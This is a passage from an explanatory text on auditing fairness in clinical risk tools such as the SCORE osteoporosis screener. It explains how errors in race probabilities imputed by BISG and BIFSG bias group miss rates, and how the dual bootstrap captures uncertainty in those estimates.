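Their example is SCORE, which estimates a woman's risk of osteoporosis to help decide whether she needs a bone scan. They built their own version from the insurance claims of older women in Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and tested it on 100,000 records. To compare the tool's errors across groups, they estimated how often it misses the disease (the false negative rate) and how often it wrongly flags healthy women (the false positive rate) in each group. They did this by proportional weighting, with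 probabilities from BISG and a modified BIFSG.

For the false negative rate, let F be a group's weighted estimate, f the rate for all women together, and s the group's share of the women with osteoporosis. The auditor can calculate F and f from the data and obtain s from published disease rates. The unknown quantities are ε, the average amount by which the group's probability is too high among women whom the tool missed, and ε′, the same for women whom it detected. Then

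bias = [f(1 − F)ε − F(1 − f)ε′] ÷ s

The auditor chooses a range for ε and ε′ and calculates the smallest and largest true rates that fit. (The paper adds the bias to the estimate where its own formula calls for subtraction, but this makes no difference if the assumed errors extend equally far in both directions.)

Suppose the tool misses 30% of all women with osteoporosis and an estimated 38% of those in a group that makes up a tenth of women with the disease. The table shows what the group's true miss rate could be. "Unrelated" means the probabilities are off by the same amount for missed and detected women. "Related", the worst case, means they are too high for one set and too low for the other.

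| Assumed error in the group's share | True rate, errors unrelated | True rate, errors related |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.6% to 38.4% | 35.7% to 40.3% |
| 10% | 37.2% to 38.8% | 33.5% to 42.5% |
| 20% | 36.4% to 39.6% | 29.0% to 47.0% |

The finding that the tool serves this group worse than average survives every assumption except a 20% error in the worst case.

Wastvedt and colleagues tested the same three levels of error and the levels they had observed for BISG and BIFSG among people who bought health insurance on a government website. They compared Black, Hispanic, White, and American Indian or Alaska Native women. With BIFSG's observed error, the false positive rates barely changed under either assumption. If the errors were unrelated to the tool's mistakes, some differences between groups remained even at high levels of error. In the worst case, with 20% error, the ranges for all four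 groups overlapped, so an auditor could no longer be sure that the rates differed.

The researchers consider an error of 20% extremely high, and if they are right, the verdict does not change. They also argue that having a name unusual for one's racial group is unrelated to osteoporosis, so the probabilities should be equally accurate for women with and without the disease.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose half of the women with a certain name and address are Black and half are White, and osteoporosis affects 10% of the Black women and 20% of the White women. Only a third of the women with the disease are then Black, but BISG still gives each of them a 50% probability of being Black. For these women the error is far above 20%, even though their names are not unusual. The error would be smaller across the whole population, because many people's race is nearly certain from their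 name and address. Osteoporosis rates differ by race, and the study needs a separate rate for each group to calculate s. An auditor should therefore take the higher levels of error seriously, although this error is not necessarily related to the tool's mistakes and so may do less harm than the worst case.

Wastvedt and colleagues also derive a limit on the bias that does not require guessing ε and ε′. If the probabilities err in the same direction for missed and detected women, the bias is at most (1 + F) times the relative error in the group's share. The auditor can find that error by adding up the probabilities for all women with osteoporosis and comparing the total with published figures. In the example, a 10% error gives a limit of 13.8 points. The actual bias with unrelated errors is only 0.8 points, so the limit holds but is too loose for the auditor to conclude much from it.

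### Uncertainty in the race probabilities

Even a method without systematic errors estimates its race probabilities from limited data. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, point out that auditors usually treat these probabilities as exact when they calculate confidence intervals. The intervals then account for sampling variation in the audit data, but not in the data used to build the race model.

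Their solution, the *dual bootstrap*, extends the *bootstrap*, a standard way to measure uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap repeatedly draws a random sample of the audited patients, in which some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the disparity each time to see how much it varies. The dual bootstrap also resamples the records used to train the race model and refits the model each time.

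The difference can be large when training records are scarce. In a simulation with 100 training records and 5,000 audited people, the ordinary method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 54% of the time. The dual bootstrap's intervals did so 94% of the time but were about ten times as wide. With 5,000 training records, the figures were 83% for the ordinary method and 94% for the dual bootstrap. Auditing more people without adding training records made the ordinary intervals less reliable, because they became narrower while the model's errors stayed the same.

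Lu and colleagues then applied both methods to 100,000 patients from the American Family Cohort. They used 80,000 to train a machine learning model that predicts race from names and location, and estimated rates of asthma, obesity and diabetes among the other 20,000. The intervals were essentially as wide as before for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. They were much wider, in some cases twice as wide, for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, multiracial patients, and those in the "Other" category.

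The training data included few patients from these smaller groups. American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up about 0.7% of the cohort that Gosciak and colleagues studied, so a training set of 80,000 would include fewer than 600 of them. When Lu and colleagues built a training set with equal numbers from every group, the extra width almost disappeared.

BISG has less of this problem because it relies on census tables that cover millions of people. Its main source of chance error is the American Community Survey, which reaches only a sample of households in each neighbourhood. The Census Bureau does not release the individual answers, so Lu and colleagues used its published margins of error to simulate other results the survey could have produced. Accounting for this sampling error barely changed the uncertainty for most groups in national simulations. The tax-audit study used the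 same method and found only slightly larger margins of error.

American Indians and Alaska Natives were again an exception, but this time their estimates became more certain, with the typical error falling from 0.18 to 0.11. The survey recorded none of them in most neighbourhoods, so ordinary BISG gives everyone there zero probability of belonging to the group. The new method gives them a probability above zero, so more people count towards the group's average. This helped because the simulated outcomes were unrelated to race. If the people in those neighbourhoods differ from American Indians and Alaska Natives elsewhere, counting them could make the estimate worse.

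Lu and colleagues conclude that bias is probably a larger source of error in BISG than chance. Their intervals do not account for bias, because they are calculated as if the assumption behind proportional weighting were true. For large groups, an auditor would therefore gain more by asking a random sample of patients their race and checking the estimates against the answers than by calculating a more careful interval.
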